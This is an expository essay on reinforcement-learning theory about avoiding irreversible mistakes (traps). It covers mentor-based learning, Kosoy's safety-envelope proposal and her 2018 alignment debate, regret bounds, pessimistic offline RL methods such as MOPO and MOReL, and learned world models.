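Kosoy measures the learner's regret against the best policy, while Plaut and colleagues measure it against the mentor. Suppose the untested lever is harmless but an overcautious engineer never pulls it. A learner that copies this engineer earns half of what it could, yet has zero regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure. Kosoy's learner also never pulls the lever, because it concludes that it must be in the bad world, and its regret against the best policy is high. Kosoy's theorem does not apply here because an engineer who never takes the optimal action is not ε-sane.

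A teacher who sometimes does something dangerous causes more damage. Suppose the untested lever breaks the machine on one pull in a hundred. The engineer knows this but pulls it once by accident, and the machine survives. Kosoy's learner then rules out every hypothesis under which the engineer never pulls that lever. If the remaining hypotheses imply that the lever is worth pulling, the learner keeps pulling it until the machine breaks, which takes 100 pulls on average.

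Telling the learner that engineers make mistakes doesn't help. If every hypothesis gives the advisor at least a tiny probability of taking each action, then every action passes the check, so the learner never delegates, and it explores like ordinary PSRL. The check could require the advisor's probability to exceed a small threshold instead of zero, but Kosoy's theorem does not cover that rule.

In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, a learner that copies a fatal action from the mentor has no regret for it, because the mentor's own run ends the same way. An inconsistent mentor is a problem for the proof, which requires some policy in the class to predict the mentor's action at every step. Without this assumption, standard prediction bounds are of order √T, which Plaut and colleagues say is too weak to give sublinear regret.

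A teacher who knows no more than the learner behaves the same way in both worlds. Everything the learner can observe before the first pull of the untested lever is then the same in both, so the Heaven-or-Hell argument applies as if there were no teacher, and regret relative to the best policy grows in proportion to T in at least one world. Kosoy's assumptions exclude such a teacher, since an ε-sane advisor must sometimes pull the lever in the good world and never in the bad one, which is impossible without knowing which world it is. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues still holds, but only because it defines regret relative to the teacher. If the engineer tries the lever out of curiosity and the learner copies this and breaks the machine, the learner has no regret relative to the engineer.

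## Irreversible mistakes with no teacher

A learner with no teacher can know about traps only from its prior or from observations it can make safely. Kosoy calls a prior unlearnable if no algorithm's Bayesian regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, and she notes that priors containing traps are unlearnable in general. The two-lever machine that never restarts is an example.

Some priors with traps are learnable, however. Suppose the machine has a warning lamp that is lit in the bad world and dark in the good one. The trap is still there, but the learner can learn about it by looking at the lamp. Kosoy thinks people often study dangers this way, from a safe distance.

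### Two problems that are too hard to compute

If a prior is unlearnable, the learner can still try to follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward averaged over the prior. This policy is easy to find for the machine. Over a long run, the learner should pull the untested lever if the probability of the bad world is below about 1/2.

Kosoy states that finding the Bayes-optimal policy and deciding whether a given prior is learnable are both, in general, NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

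One construction proves both claims. The learner must set 100 switches up or down, once each and in order. Under each hypothesis, three particular settings are lucky. The first lucky setting sends the learner to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever. If it makes none of them, it goes to hell after the last switch, where the reward is 0 forever.

Until the learner reaches heaven, all the remaining hypotheses look alike, so its policy amounts to a list of 100 settings. The panel has only 102 states, but there are about 10³⁰ possible lists. The learner reaches heaven in every world only if its list contains a lucky setting for every hypothesis. Deciding whether such a list exists is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. If one exists, the learner can follow it and its regret goes to zero. If none exists, every list leads to hell in at least one world, so with N equally likely hypotheses the Bayesian regret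 cannot fall below 1/N in the limit. Deciding whether the prior is learnable is therefore at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. So is finding the Bayes-optimal policy, since that policy would show whether the learner can reach heaven in every world.

### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy therefore looks for types of learnable prior that a computer can recognize. In her proposal, the "expanding safety envelope", each hypothesis comes with a list of actions for every state. The list must meet two conditions:

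- Every action on it is safe, which means that it does not lower the best achievable long-run reward under that hypothesis.
- In every state, it includes an action that is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons.

The ε-sane advisor from the previous section has to meet almost the same conditions, but here the hypotheses contain the knowledge that the advisor supplied.

Suppose a machine has a dial with settings 0, 1, 2 and 3, which give rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 per step. There may be a limit setting, which breaks the machine forever, as does every higher setting. The learner considers four hypotheses: the limit is 1, 2 or 3, or there is none. It knows that the machine shakes at the setting just below the limit. Each hypothesis has a list of all the settings that are safe if it is true. The learner then repeats three steps.

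1. **Select.** It finds the actions that are on the list of every hypothesis it still considers possible. At first, this is only setting 0.
2. **Explore.** It chooses among these actions at random until it knows their effects.
3. **Update.** It discards the hypotheses that do not fit. If the machine shakes at setting 0, the limit is 1 and the learner stays at 0, which is the best it can do. If the machine runs quietly, all three remaining hypotheses list setting 1, so the learner can now use that setting too.

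If there is no limit, the learner reaches setting 3 after three rounds. If one step at each new setting is enough, it loses 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2 compared with an agent that starts at setting 3, no matter how long it runs. It never breaks the machine under any of the four hypotheses.

If no action is on every list, the agent in Kosoy's thought experiment "explodes", and the prior fails the test. A computer can run this test in advance. Under any one hypothesis, an agent that picks at random from a fixed set of actions eventually settles in a group of states that it never leaves. These groups do not overlap, so there are no more groups than states. Kosoy argues that we can also treat the groups as separate in later rounds, because an agent that reaches one state in a group can reach every other state in that group.

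With S states and N hypotheses, the computer therefore follows at most SN cases per round. It can determine in polynomial time whether the agent runs out of safe actions and whether it discovers enough of them to find an optimal policy. But N can be very large, since 20 unknown yes-or-no facts make about a million hypotheses.

The test also rejects some priors that are learnable. For example, a panel might have two switches, where the lucky settings are "1 up" and "2 up" under one hypothesis and "1 up" and "2 down" under the other. A learner that sets switch 1 up reaches heaven under both hypotheses. But setting it down also counts as safe, because an agent that knew the true hypothesis could still use switch 2. A random explorer sets switch 1 down half the time, and after that neither position of switch 2 is lucky under both hypotheses.

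Listing only the best actions would solve this problem, since setting switch 1 up is best under both hypotheses. In the dial example, however, these lists would have no setting in common, and the agent would explode at once. So the test's result depends on who draws up the lists and how, which the proposal does not specify.

### What a regret bound would have to include

Kosoy did not give a regret bound for priors that pass the test and listed finding one as an open question. Her later regret analyses deal with other problems. Her master's thesis covers a version of linear bandits with incomplete models, and bandits have no states in which a mistake could leave the learner stuck. In their 2025 bounds, Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as a separate round.

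The learner must be certain that an action is safe, but random observations never give complete certainty. Suppose the machine shakes on only one step in ten at the setting just below its limit. The probability that it runs for n steps at that setting without shaking is then 0.9ⁿ. A learner that waits n steps at each setting before turning the dial up loses at most 1.2n by waiting. Its expected loss from breaking the machine is below 0.9ⁿT, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a run of one million steps, n = 132 brings the expected loss from breaking the machine below 1, so the regret is below 160.

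In this example, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, even though one mistake would be fatal. The learner must know roughly how long the run is to choose n, as it did with a teacher. A general bound would also have to depend on how reliable the warning signs are. If shaking occurred on one step in a thousand, the same learner would have to wait about 13,800 steps at each setting.

Without any warning at setting 2, the learner could not distinguish "the limit is 3" from "there is no limit", and it would stay at 2 forever. Removing one of these hypotheses from the prior would let the prior pass the test. If "the limit is 3" has a probability of 0.1 per cent, removing it means accepting a 0.1 per cent risk that the learner breaks the machine.

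Kosoy asks whether a computer can find the most probable set of hypotheses that passes. She suspects that it can find only an approximately best set, and that the question is related to the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about how well efficient algorithms can approximate solutions to certain problems. She also suggests requiring a learner to still try to avoid later traps if a hypothesis it discarded turns out to be true.

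### Quasi-traps

Kosoy extends the idea to harmful but reversible mistakes, which she calls quasi-traps because they resemble traps over short periods. A machine that takes a million steps to restart is effectively broken for a learner with only 10,000 steps left.

One objection to regret bounds based on the diameter, the bias span or the mixing time is that the worst possible mistake determines the whole guarantee. An example with a dial shows how much better a bound could be. Suppose a broken machine restarts after D steps on average, and the learner waits n steps at each dial setting, until 0.9ⁿD is below 1. For D = 10,000, it waits 88 steps per setting and its regret is at most about 106. For D = 1,000,000, the wait is 132 steps and the regret at most about 158. Increasing D a hundredfold therefore raises this bound by about half, whereas a bound proportional to D would rise a hundredfold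 and one proportional to √D tenfold.

This does not contradict the lower bound of Auer and colleagues, because that bound applies to learners with no information about how states are related, and the learner with the dial has the information that shaking means danger.

Kosoy complained in 2018 that known bounds require many times more steps than the reset time or the mixing time. For the machine with D = 1,000, the UCRL2 bound guarantees nothing until hundreds of millions of average restart times have passed. Kosoy thinks a model-based learner should be able to extrapolate from what it knows before the environment has gone through even one full cycle.

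She hopes for bounds that would imply faster learning from less data. In problems with resets, these bounds would imply learning within an episode. She says systems such as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, do not do this. The bounds would depend on how often the best route passes a point where a wrong step is irreversible or nearly so. For example, a cliff path has many such points, but a road across a field has few, even if there is a cliff beyond the field.

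Kosoy also proposes replacing the principle of optimism behind UCRL2. The learner should be optimistic where it can resolve its uncertainty with little loss and pessimistic where finding out would mean a large loss. She says only that this might be a good enough approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

### The 2018 debate about learning and thinking

In a 2018 research agenda on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), Kosoy asks how humanity as a whole has avoided traps. Children have parents to warn them and evolution has supplied some knowledge, but this chain of teachers must start somewhere. She tentatively suggests that the environment is fairly favourable, in that one person or a small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap. Human history therefore roughly resembles learning with resets, where each life is an episode.

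A critic replied in the comments that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning. The critic's examples were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and nuclear deterrence. Nobody is born with the knowledge needed to handle these, and no one could discover it alone in a lifetime. The critic added that humanity cannot fully explore its present situation by experiment, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence.

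Kosoy answered that by "learning" she means only that the agent does not know the environment at the start, so the term covers any kind of algorithm, including one that thinks. She also considered CFCs weak evidence, because governments acted after some damage was visible and no small group could have used CFCs to destroy humanity.

She added that even existing algorithms do not rely purely on trial and error. A posterior sampler does not need to try an action that its posterior already rules out. She wants to describe environments in which an agent can learn enough about each trap before reaching it, which is the opposite of starting wars to test theories.

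The critic then asked about an agent that assigns 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, for example because it eliminates other destructive technologies for a long time. A posterior sampler would act on this hypothesis in 5 per cent of its rounds. If its peacetime observations don't change that probability, the chance that it starts a war exceeds one half after 14 rounds.

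Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because the agent's initial policy favours peace and so loses value much faster under that hypothesis than under the more likely one. But an ordinary posterior sampler lowers the probability of a hypothesis only when the data count against it, however badly the sampler's current policy would do if the hypothesis were true. So the critic is right about posterior sampling, and Kosoy's reply needs a different algorithm with a new rule for discarding hypotheses.

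She had sketched such a rule earlier in the exchange. It adjusts the prior so that

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−β × regret),

where the regret is what the agent's own policy would suffer under that hypothesis, and β controls how optimistic the agent is. The policy in turn must be nearly Bayes-optimal for the new probabilities, so the two have to fit each other.

Suppose the right decision about war is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and let β be 5. If the policy is peace, the probability of the pro-war hypothesis falls from 5 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, and peace is the best policy for the new prior. War is also a solution, because under that policy the same formula raises the probability to about 89 per cent, which makes war the best policy. Kosoy mentions the option of allowing only Pareto-efficient solutions, which would select peace here because its expected regret is lower.

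That would not help with Heaven or Hell, in which the agent faces a panel with two buttons. If both arrangements are equally likely at first, one solution assigns a 99.3 per cent probability to the first button being heaven and another assigns the same probability to the second, so the agent becomes confident without having learned anything.

The critic called the rule a hack because the agent would expect good outcomes in general, not for specific reasons. For the panel with two buttons, the critic recommended accepting that no guarantee is possible and maximizing expected reward under a good prior. Kosoy objected that an agent with a simple prior can be paranoid. If it thinks lifting its left arm could plausibly lead to hell, it will never lift the arm and so never learn that doing so is harmless. She also wanted a theory to explain why intelligence works in the actual world. The critic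 was satisfied with the explanation that evolution selected a working prior from many.

Kosoy's idea of learning about each danger in time can also be written as a condition on a series of policies. The first policy runs for T₀ steps with a small rate ε₀ of falling into traps per step, where ε₀T₀ is much smaller than 1. After learning from these steps, the agent moves to a more powerful policy that also has a small rate, and so on. With ε₀ = 10⁻⁶ and T₀ = 10,000, the risk in the first stage is about 1 per cent. The total risk across all stages must also stay small, so later policies that run for longer need much lower rates.

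Kosoy conceded that it was unclear whether such a condition requires anything more than that the prior be learnable. Her safety envelope is more informative in this respect because a prior can be tested for it without already having a successful learning algorithm.

She also pointed out that what counts as a trap depends on how one divides the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment, and an agent that knows it still has to guess. Pressing either button then causes no regret, although the agent goes to hell just as often.

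### Which features of the world could support a theorem

The critic did agree that some facts about the world help people avoid traps, and listed several. Physical laws are the same everywhere and at all times. They act locally, and the predictable effects of most actions fade after a while. Small systems often resemble large ones, as a city resembles a nation. Kosoy added that many natural relationships are analytic functions, so knowing one exactly on an interval determines it everywhere else. A proof can use these facts only if each is stated as a precise assumption.

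If the same laws hold everywhere, a learner can apply the result of one test in many places. Kosoy's essay on entropy makes this assumption for its cellular automata. But the assumption doesn't make the test safe, because the first pull of a lever may be fatal even if all levers work alike.

A learner can limit its regret when an irreversible mistake damages only part of the environment. Suppose a factory has M identical machines that never restart after breaking, and each contributes 1/M of the reward. The learner tries an untested lever on one machine first. If the lever is harmless, the learner loses at most 1/2 by delaying its use on the other machines. If the lever breaks the machine, the learner loses 1/(2M) per step from then on, or about T/(2M) in total, which is 500 for 1,000 machines and a million steps. The regret is at most of order √T if there are at least √T machines.

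Kosoy similarly suggested, though only informally, that a theory could allow irreversible changes as long as they are local and there is enough space. The locality assumption fails if damage spreads. For example, if each broken machine breaks its neighbour, a single test that breaks one machine eventually destroys the factory.

Another workable assumption is that effects fade. The energy condition in NEORL is of this type. Kosoy describes the combination of locality, fading effects and many agents as a special case of an environment that is effectively reversible unless an agent applies too much "optimization power". She suggests measuring this power partly by how far the agent departs from some baseline policy. An agent that achieves much more than people do may depart far from what people have tried, and the assumption would then no longer protect it.

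Past survival is limited evidence for such assumptions. Kosoy argues that causing great destruction must be hard, because no gene has destroyed all life on Earth in billions of years. The critic replies that most species have died out and that foreseeable technology could kill nearly all humans. The evidence is also biased, because nobody would be left to observe a planet where a gene had destroyed all life.

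Resemblance between small and large systems is too vague to be an assumption by itself. Heat production in a chemical reactor grows with its volume, but heat escapes through its surface, so a small reactor may be stable when a large one of the same shape overheats. A theorem would need to specify how behaviour changes with size, and the learner would have to know this rule or be able to learn it safely.

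Analytic functions also need a further restriction. Suppose the probability that a machine breaks at dial setting x, for x between 0 and 1, is either 0 at every setting or x²⁰. Both functions are analytic, and they differ by less than one in a million at all settings up to 0.5. But at setting 1 the machine never breaks under the first function and always breaks under the second. Exact knowledge of the function below 0.5 would be enough to tell which one is correct, but no realistic number of tests at those settings would be.

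A limit on the complexity of the function makes extrapolation possible. If the difference between two candidate functions is a polynomial of degree d, and they differ by at most η for settings up to 0.5, then by a classical result on Chebyshev polynomials they differ at setting 1 by at most 3η for d = 1, 99η for d = 3 and about 23 million η for d = 10. A proof could use this assumption for small d, but the assumption excludes sudden thresholds, such as a fuse that blows at a certain current. Kosoy contrasts analytic functions with computer programs that contain "if" clauses, for which no amount of data from one region determines what happens outside it.

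She also considers the more general assumption that an agent can determine the whole environment by studying the states it can move back and forth between. This would make traps avoidable by definition, but a very wide range of priors satisfies the assumption, and it gives no reason to choose one over another. Identical laws combined with local damage seem the most promising of the assumptions considered here, because together they make a test informative and limit the harm it can do.

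### Whether any real action is recoverable

A later discussion questioned whether regret bounds are of any use for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How Important Are MDPs for AGI Safety* argues that the main benefit of modelling the world as a finite MDP is that the agent doesn't have to evaluate the same plan twice. It suggests treating the agent's entire history as the state instead.

The author objected in the comments that no action in the real world is recoverable, and that nobody can be sure an action is optimal when the agent picks it by itself. By this argument, a regret bound would be realistic only if the agent asked an optimal teacher about every action, which would make the agent useless.

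Kosoy gave three replies:

- A subjective regret bound, one that depends on the agent's prior, does not require every action to be recoverable. Some actions must be approximately recoverable, and in the real world some are.
- Rational behaviour towards irreversible actions should still lead to mathematical conditions, some of which may look like regret bounds. Finite MDPs are a natural place to start looking for them.
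- Any candidate algorithm for AGI should have low regret under priors where all actions are recoverable. Kosoy calls this a sanity test, which is necessary but not sufficient.

Regret depends only on lost reward, so an agent can recover from a mistake without returning to exactly the same state. A repaired machine has a different history from one that never broke, but it may yield just as much reward from then on. The objection is strongest if recovery does require returning to the same state. When the state is the agent's entire history, no state occurs twice, so the diameter is always infinite, but the bias span can still be finite.

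A regret bound limits the total loss, so it also doesn't require certainty about each action. Plaut and colleagues' learner has sublinear regret relative to its mentor even though it asks about a shrinking share of its steps. These answers do not help with actions that permanently reduce the achievable reward, which is why Kosoy's first reply requires only some actions to be recoverable.

The sanity test is reasonable for an algorithm that takes its prior as an input. If the prior rules out traps, the agent has no reason to be so cautious that it never learns. But passing the test is weak evidence of safety, because posterior sampling passes it and, in the critic's example, would still start a nuclear war in 5 per cent of its rounds.

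## Planning from recorded data with no further trials

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed record of what someone else did in the environment, without experimenting itself. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the examples of medicine and driving, where large records exist but trial and error is costly or risky.

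The learner doesn't act while it learns, so it accumulates no regret in the usual sense. The theorems instead bound the final policy's loss, which is the expected reward of some comparator policy minus that of the final policy.

### How planning finds the model's mistakes

Suppose an operator has run the two-lever machine for a million steps, pulling only the safe lever and logging every step. The log would be the same in the good world and the bad one, so a model fitted to it can predict anything for the untested lever. A neural network trained on a million pulls that left the machine running will probably predict that the untested lever does too. The planner then computes a gain of 1 for that lever and pulls it. In the bad world, the pull breaks the machine, which never restarts, so the planner collects a reward of 1 once and nothing after that.

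Planning also makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the machine has 100 untested levers that all break it, and the model correctly predicts this for 99 of them but overrates the other. The planner compares all 100 and picks the overrated one because it looks best. Underrating a lever usually does less harm, since the planner just avoids it.

Chance produces the same effect when the record includes every action. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit problem, where the learner estimates each lever's reward by averaging noisy observations. Suppose one lever has an average reward of 0.5 and 10,000 records, while 100 others have an average reward of 0 and one record each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of those 100 observations is about 2.5 on average, so a learner that picks the lever with the highest estimate almost certainly picks one whose average reward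 is 0.

A decomposition used by Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, shows where the loss comes from. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π, V̂(π) for its value in the model, and π̂ for the planner's choice. Then

V(π) − V(π̂) = [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the comparator π, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the value of π̂. By the simulation lemma, each of these two depends on the model's errors along that policy's path. The first bracket is small if the data cover the comparator's path well, but the last can still be large, because π̂ may go where there is no data. An offline learner cannot correct the model by following π̂ and collecting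 data there, as an online learner would.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) tested planning without safeguards on simulated walking robots. At first, this worked about as well as some earlier offline methods. After a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, however, performance could drop quickly in three of the four test environments, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors in the model.

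### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism. The learner fits a model, estimates how wrong the model could be about each state-action pair, lowers the value of the uncertain pairs, and then plans. In the bandit example, it could subtract 4/√n from the average reward of a lever with n records. The good lever's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.46, while the highest estimate among the others falls from about 2.5 to about −1.5.

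The MOPO algorithm (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty λu from the reward of each action, where u is an upper bound on the model's error for that state-action pair. For rewards of at most 1, the theory sets λ to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. λ is this large because the effects of a wrong prediction may last for the whole planning horizon. Even if the model predicts that the untested lever never breaks the machine, the penalized reward 1 − 99u exceeds the safe lever's 1/2 only when u is below about 0.005. With no records of the untested lever, u is 1, so the planner does not choose it.

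Kidambi and colleagues' algorithm, MOReL, forbids uncertain actions instead. It reverses the R-max rule by making unknown actions lead to an extra state, called HALT, that gives the lowest reward forever rather than the highest. Yu and colleagues think their softer penalty may have an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

Optimism suits a learner that can recover from mistakes, because trying an overrated action produces data that correct the estimate. A pessimistic learner in that position might never try the lever, so its regret in the good world would grow in proportion to T. An offline learner cannot revise its policy, so an overrated action does lasting damage. Jin and colleagues point out that the pessimistic penalty is the exploration bonus of an optimistic algorithm with its sign reversed.

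### What pessimism guarantees

If the penalties are large enough, the model never overrates any policy, so the last bracket in the decomposition is at most zero. The first bracket now includes both the model's error and the penalty. In Jin and colleagues' setting, with episodes of H steps, this gives

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ E_π[Γ(s_h, a_h)],

where Γ is the uncertainty about the expected value of taking action a_h in state s_h, and the sum runs over the H steps of the comparator's path. They state the bound for the best policy. Yu and colleagues prove a discounted version that holds for every comparator at once, with the uncertainty measured along the path that the comparator would take in the learned model.

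The UCRL2 proof also sums uncertainties, but along the learner's own path, where each visit reduces them. The offline bound sums them along the comparator's path, where they stay fixed. If the comparator is the operator's own policy, these uncertainties should be small, so the learner should do at least about as well as the operator.

This guarantee does not require that the learner can recover from mistakes. If a broken machine never restarts, the pessimistic planner still pulls only the safe lever and earns as much as the operator. The log passes the operator's knowledge of the danger to the learner, much as a teacher's answers do. But the amount of data the learner needs now depends on the horizon H. For a linear MDP with d features, Jin and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of order d^(3/2) H²/√K from K recorded episodes that cover the best policy well. With one feature for each of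 the four state-action pairs (d = 4) and H = 100, this bound falls below the highest possible reward of 100 only after 640,000 episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

Pessimism does not reduce the worst-case loss, however. The Heaven-or-Hell argument still applies, because the operator's log is the same in both worlds. For bandits, *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that any method's worst-case loss is at least of order 1/√n, where n is the number of records of the least-recorded action. It also shows that no offline method can be close to the best possible on every individual problem, and justifies pessimism using a weighted worst-case criterion. In practice, pessimism is useful because it protects the reward the operator already earns.

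### Coverage of a single good policy

A log covers a policy if it contains enough data on the actions the policy takes in the states it visits. One common measure divides the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair by that pair's share of the log, and takes the largest ratio. If the policy spends half its time on a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the log, the largest ratio is at least 50. It is infinite if the policy ever uses a pair missing from the log.

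Older theorems required the data to cover all policies, so a machine's log would need to include pulls that might destroy the machine. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that researchers have since weakened this requirement to coverage of a single policy and established the best possible sample size for model-based offline learning. Poor coverage still weakens the bounds. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with five features in which a ratio of 10,000 makes the bound vacuous, although a large enough dataset would compensate for any finite ratio.

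The data can cover a policy that nobody followed. If one operator's log records a route from A to B and another's records a route from B to C, the learner can combine them to plan a route from A to C.

Missing data causes little loss if the best policy stays within the region the data covers for many steps. Kidambi and colleagues bound this loss, as a share of the full range of possible values, by the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 60 per cent if N is 50 and 0.7 per cent if N is 500. They also prove that no offline method can avoid such losses entirely. If the best policy spends 0.2 per cent of its discounted time on unrecorded pairs, every offline method loses at least 0.5 per cent of the range in some environment.

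The theorems also assume that the logged state contains everything that affects both the operator's choice and the outcome. Suppose the operator watches a warning lamp that the log omits, and pulls a lever only when the lamp is dark. The log then contains many harmless pulls, so even a pessimistic planner treats the lever as safe and may pull it when the lamp is lit. Jin and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the recorded outcomes to follow the same transition probabilities that apply when the learner's policy runs.

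### Long-run reward and the states a good policy only passes through

A policy that performs well over a fixed horizon may still fail eventually. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, therefore study the gain, which is the long-run average reward per step. Their bound depends only on the policy that the data cover, whereas earlier offline bounds for the gain depended on the slowest mixing time or the largest bias span of any policy.

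Let μ(s) be the share of time that the best policy spends in state s in the long run. Its hitting radius R is the longest expected time it needs to reach a central state from any starting state, where the central state is the one that makes this time shortest. Suppose the record contains at least about

m × μ(s) + R²

samples of the best policy's action in every state s. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the learner's gain is then within √(S × (span + 1)/m) of the best, where S is the number of states and the span is that of the best policy.

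For the machine in the bad world with an average restart time of 100 steps, the span is 50 and R is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a loss of at most 0.01 per step requires about a million samples of the safe lever and 10,000 of the broken machine. With a restart time of 1,000 steps, the safe lever requires ten times as many samples and the broken machine a hundred times as many. The number of actions affects these requirements only through a logarithm.

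The algorithm plans with a discount factor whose horizon equals the total number of samples. Earlier penalties grew with the horizon, so they would have been far too large here. Zurek and colleagues base their penalty on how much value differs between states. They also cap the highest state values that an action rarely leads to, because otherwise a better outcome could increase the penalty by more than it increases the expected value. The algorithm treats an action with no records as leading to the worst state. It does not need to know the span or how well the data cover the best policy.

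The R² term is surprising because it requires data from states where the best policy spends no time in the long run. Zurek and colleagues show with an example why such data are necessary. In terms of the machine, suppose two levers both give a reward of 1 per step, but one breaks the machine once in a million pulls. A broken machine has two buttons, where one restarts it with probability 1/100 per step and the other does nothing. The best policy uses the harmless lever, so in the long run the machine is always running.

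Suppose the record has a million samples of each lever and 100 of each button. With a probability of about 13 per cent, it contains neither a breakage nor a restart, and the learner can only guess which lever and which button are the good ones. Choosing only the lever wrongly reduces the gain by about 0.0001 per step, because repairs are quick. If the learner also chooses the wrong button, the machine eventually breaks and stays broken, so the gain is 0. Under a discounted criterion with a horizon of 1,000 steps, choosing both wrongly loses only 0.1 per cent from a working start.

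If an operator never lets the machine break, the record shows how to run it but not how to recover from a breakage. More records of the running machine don't solve this problem in general, because breakages could be even rarer. But 1,000 samples of each button would almost certainly reveal the one that works. Zurek and colleagues prove that a number of these samples proportional to R can be too few, while about R² are enough.

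Their theorem assumes independent samples and an optimal policy that reaches the same set of states from every starting state. If a broken machine never restarts, R is infinite and the theorem does not apply. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) allows data from a single continuous run, but requires the data to cover all states and actions.

### Plans unlike anything in the record

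If the untested lever is harmless, always pulling it earns twice as much as the operator does. The theorems still give no useful bound on the loss relative to this policy, because the uncertainty along its path is as large as it can be. A pessimistic learner has no reason to try such a plan, but planning without pessimism gives no assurance that the plan will work.

A plan can safely include states and actions that weren't recorded if the model's predictions remain reliable there. In the factory from an earlier section, where breakage rates follow a straight line, records from machines 0 and 100 are enough to predict the rates of all the machines in between. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation by giving the learner recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and asking it to find a way to jump while running. On the new task, the best recorded episode scored 1,809, planning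 without MOPO's penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. In a second task, a simulated ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded episode scored 2,312, planning without the penalty scored 14, and MOPO scored 2,531.

The proof of MOPO's guarantee assumes that u is an upper bound on the model's error everywhere. In the experiments, u was the largest standard deviation predicted by any of several neural networks, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The user also has to choose λ, and choosing it by testing policies in the environment would reintroduce trial and error.

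Some recent work questions whether penalties are the best way to handle unfamiliar situations. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that penalties limit how much a learner can gain from a model that generalizes well, and samples from a distribution over models instead. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove that mild but uneven pessimism can generalize worse than strong pessimism that respects a task's symmetry. If a task is the same in every direction but the recorded data cover some directions better than others, the penalties can distort the policy.

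None of these methods can detect an error that the record gives no reason to suspect. For example, if the record covers only machines 0 and 100, the estimated uncertainty for the factory machine with the cracked part is small. The penalty is therefore small, and the planner pulls the lever.

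## Planning in learned world models

Data recorded from one machine supports plans only for similar machines. A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action. It might draw on much broader data and predict what happens in places its user has never been. A planner could then try out actions in the model instead of in the environment. The term has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among what researchers call world models, and adds that even a policy can contain one implicitly. It also notes that a model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. For example, a model of the two-lever machine must include the chance that a pull breaks the machine, but can leave out the colour of the levers.

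### Whether knowledge can replace practice

Ruthenis (2023) argues in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* that it is possible to become good at something without trial and error. In his account, a heuristic is a record that some action tends to achieve some goal in some environment. Anyone who knows the goal and how the environment works can calculate the heuristic, so practice adds nothing. For example, someone who has just heard the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre square is a good opening move without first playing random games. Ruthenis concludes that a superintelligent AI could enter an unfamiliar field such as nanotechnology and succeed at the first attempt.

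For MDPs, the first half of this argument is correct. A planner that has the exact transition probabilities and rewards can compute the best policy before it acts, so it has no regret. The bounds in the earlier sections limit the regret from having to learn those probabilities. Ruthenis accepts that learning them is the harder part. Outside games, the rules aren't given, and practice is often the most efficient way to infer them. But he thinks the information can also come from elsewhere. For example, engineers could in principle learn everything they need from small experiments that don't involve rockets, and then build a working rocket on the first try. They build prototypes because learning everything that way would cost far more.

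Commenters on the essay objected that people can know physical quantities only to a limited precision, so they have to test their designs. Ruthenis replied that if a technology needs more precision than anyone can reach, trial and error won't produce it either. This reply leaves out cases where feedback makes up for missing precision. Suppose each bumper on a pinball table multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. If a planner starts with the position measured to within 0.001 mm, its prediction is off by about 16 mm after six bumpers. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bumpers. A player who watches the ball doesn't need such a long prediction, because she can respond to each bounce.

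The commenter who raised pinball was more concerned with unfamiliar tables. Each has its own worn bumpers and uneven spots, so no intelligence could play one at expert level from a photograph alone. The commenter conceded that thousands of practice games would be unnecessary if sensors tracked the ball across the whole table and off each bumper at several angles. Ruthenis took this as agreement, since such measurements reveal the table's structure without any practice.

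The remaining dispute is whether existing data can eliminate the need for new experiments. Ruthenis cites AlphaFold, a program that largely solved protein structure prediction using existing datasets. This is a good example of getting more out of old data, although that data came from other people's experiments. Another commenter points to drug development, where machine learning helps select promising molecules but most of them still fail in testing.

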